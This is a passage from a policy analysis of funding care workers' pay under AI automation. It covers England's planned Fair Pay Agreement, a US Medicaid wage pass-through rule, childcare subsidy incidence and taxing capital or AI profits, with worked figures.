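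No pay agreement exists yet, so all these figures are projections. Draft regulations, *The Adult Social Care Negotiating Body for England Regulations 2026*, would create the body to negotiate one. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New Chair to lead landmark care worker pay talks* (2026), talks will begin in April 2027 and the first settlement will take effect by April 2028.

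Unions and employers will have equal representation, according to Care England. *LGA warns councils 'sidelined' by social care Fair Pay Agreement* (Ford, 2026) reports the Local Government Association's complaint that the arrangement sidelines councils, although they will pay much of the bill. In *Letter to the Prime Minister calling for a guaranteed living wage* (2026), the MP Siân Berry asked the government to act sooner by guaranteeing care workers the Real Living Wage, a voluntary rate based on living costs, before 2028. She says Scotland and Wales already do this.

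The projection also shows the limits of a single settlement. Officials assume that after the first year care pay would rise in line with average earnings, as it would without an agreement, so care workers would keep their 2.8 percent gain but wouldn't catch up any further. The annual cost would still grow, to £1.34 billion by 2035/36. If AI made average earnings rise faster, keeping care pay in line with them would cost more, and the negotiators would have to ask for that money in each new budget.

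### Making sure that public money reaches wages

A government can raise the fees it pays for care, but care firms may spend the money on something other than pay. British officials give this as one reason why councils hesitate to raise fees. A government could instead require firms to spend a minimum share of public money on pay. A rule the United States adopted in 2024 for Medicaid home care requires at least 80 percent of the payments for certain services to go to care workers' compensation, starting in 2030.

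The home care agency described earlier spends $20 of its $27 rate, or 74 percent, on pay, which gives its aides $16.67 an hour. Under an 80 percent rule, it would have to spend $21.60 on pay, which would raise the wage to $18 and leave $5.40 for everything else, instead of $7.

An inefficient agency might manage that by cutting its overheads. Its owners or office staff would then bear the cost, and clients would lose nothing. A small rural agency might have no savings to make, and so stop taking Medicaid clients. To keep $7 for overheads under the rule, an agency would need a rate of $35.

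The state could also raise its rate by $3 and require all of it to go to wages. The aide's pay would rise by 15 percent to about $19.17, and the agency would be no worse off. Taxpayers would have to pay 11 percent more for the same amount of care. If the state kept its budget fixed, it could buy only 90 percent as many hours, and clients and their families would bear the loss.

### Who gains from a childcare subsidy?

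A childcare subsidy lowers what parents pay, so they buy more care and nurseries need more staff. Carers' pay rises only as far as nurseries have to raise it to recruit them. If wages are the only cost and nurseries compete freely, the share of a small subsidy that reaches carers is:

carers' share = price elasticity of demand ÷ (price elasticity of demand + elasticity of labour supply)

Suppose the price elasticity is 0.5 and the supply of nursery staff responds to pay as strongly as that of English care workers, with an elasticity of 1.8. Carers then get about 22 percent of the subsidy and parents get the rest. If the government pays $1 towards an hour of childcare that costs $5, the price parents pay falls to about $4.22. The carer's wage rises from $20 to about $20.90, or just over 4 percent, and the amount of care grows by about 8 percent.

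A subsidy is a good way to increase the amount of childcare, but it does little to raise pay in a job that is easy to enter. It would raise pay even less if AI pushed more people to look for care jobs, since nurseries could expand without raising wages much. Taxpayers bear the cost, which rises over time if care keeps getting more expensive. If the government also fixes the fee that nurseries receive, they face the same problem as a home care agency with a fixed Medicaid rate.

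Governments can attach conditions to funding so that more of it reaches staff. In December 2024, Australia began funding a 15 percent pay rise, in two steps, for nursery workers at centres that agreed to limit fee increases. Taxpayers pay for the rise in such a scheme, so parents don't have to cut back because of it.

### Taxing capital

Most of the extra European deficit arises because capital is taxed less than labour, so raising the tax on capital is an obvious response. The deficit grows most in Slovakia and Greece, where the gap between labour and capital taxes is widest, and least in Luxembourg and the Netherlands, where it is narrowest. In the main scenario, raising the average tax rate on capital income from 19.6 to about 21.3 percent would eliminate the extra deficit if investors didn't react. Owners of capital would bear the cost, and services could grow as fast as people want.

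But if investors can move their money abroad and insist on the same return after tax, the rent on capital has to rise by about 2 percent. By the wage equation above, that would lower wages by about 3 percent and cancel the 2.8 percent gain from automation. Workers, including care workers, would then bear the tax. This is the extreme case, since buildings can't move and large countries have more influence over world returns, but it shows why a tax on capital may not fall only on its owners.

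A tax on unusually high AI profits carries less of this risk, because the investment is still worth making after the tax. Bastani and colleagues leave such profits out of their main model, but they point out that if AI raises profits' share of income, the deficit shrinks when governments tax those profits more heavily than ordinary capital income and grows when they tax them less.

Governments also have to be able to tax the profits. If foreign investors own all the capital that automation adds, and each country taxes only its own residents' capital income, the European deficit rises by 2.9 points instead of 0.87, even if governments freeze public services. If countries instead tax capital where firms use it, the deficit rises by 0.8 points when services follow demand and 0.2 points when governments freeze them. A country that rents most of its AI from foreign companies would therefore find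 it much harder to pay for care if it could tax only domestic owners.
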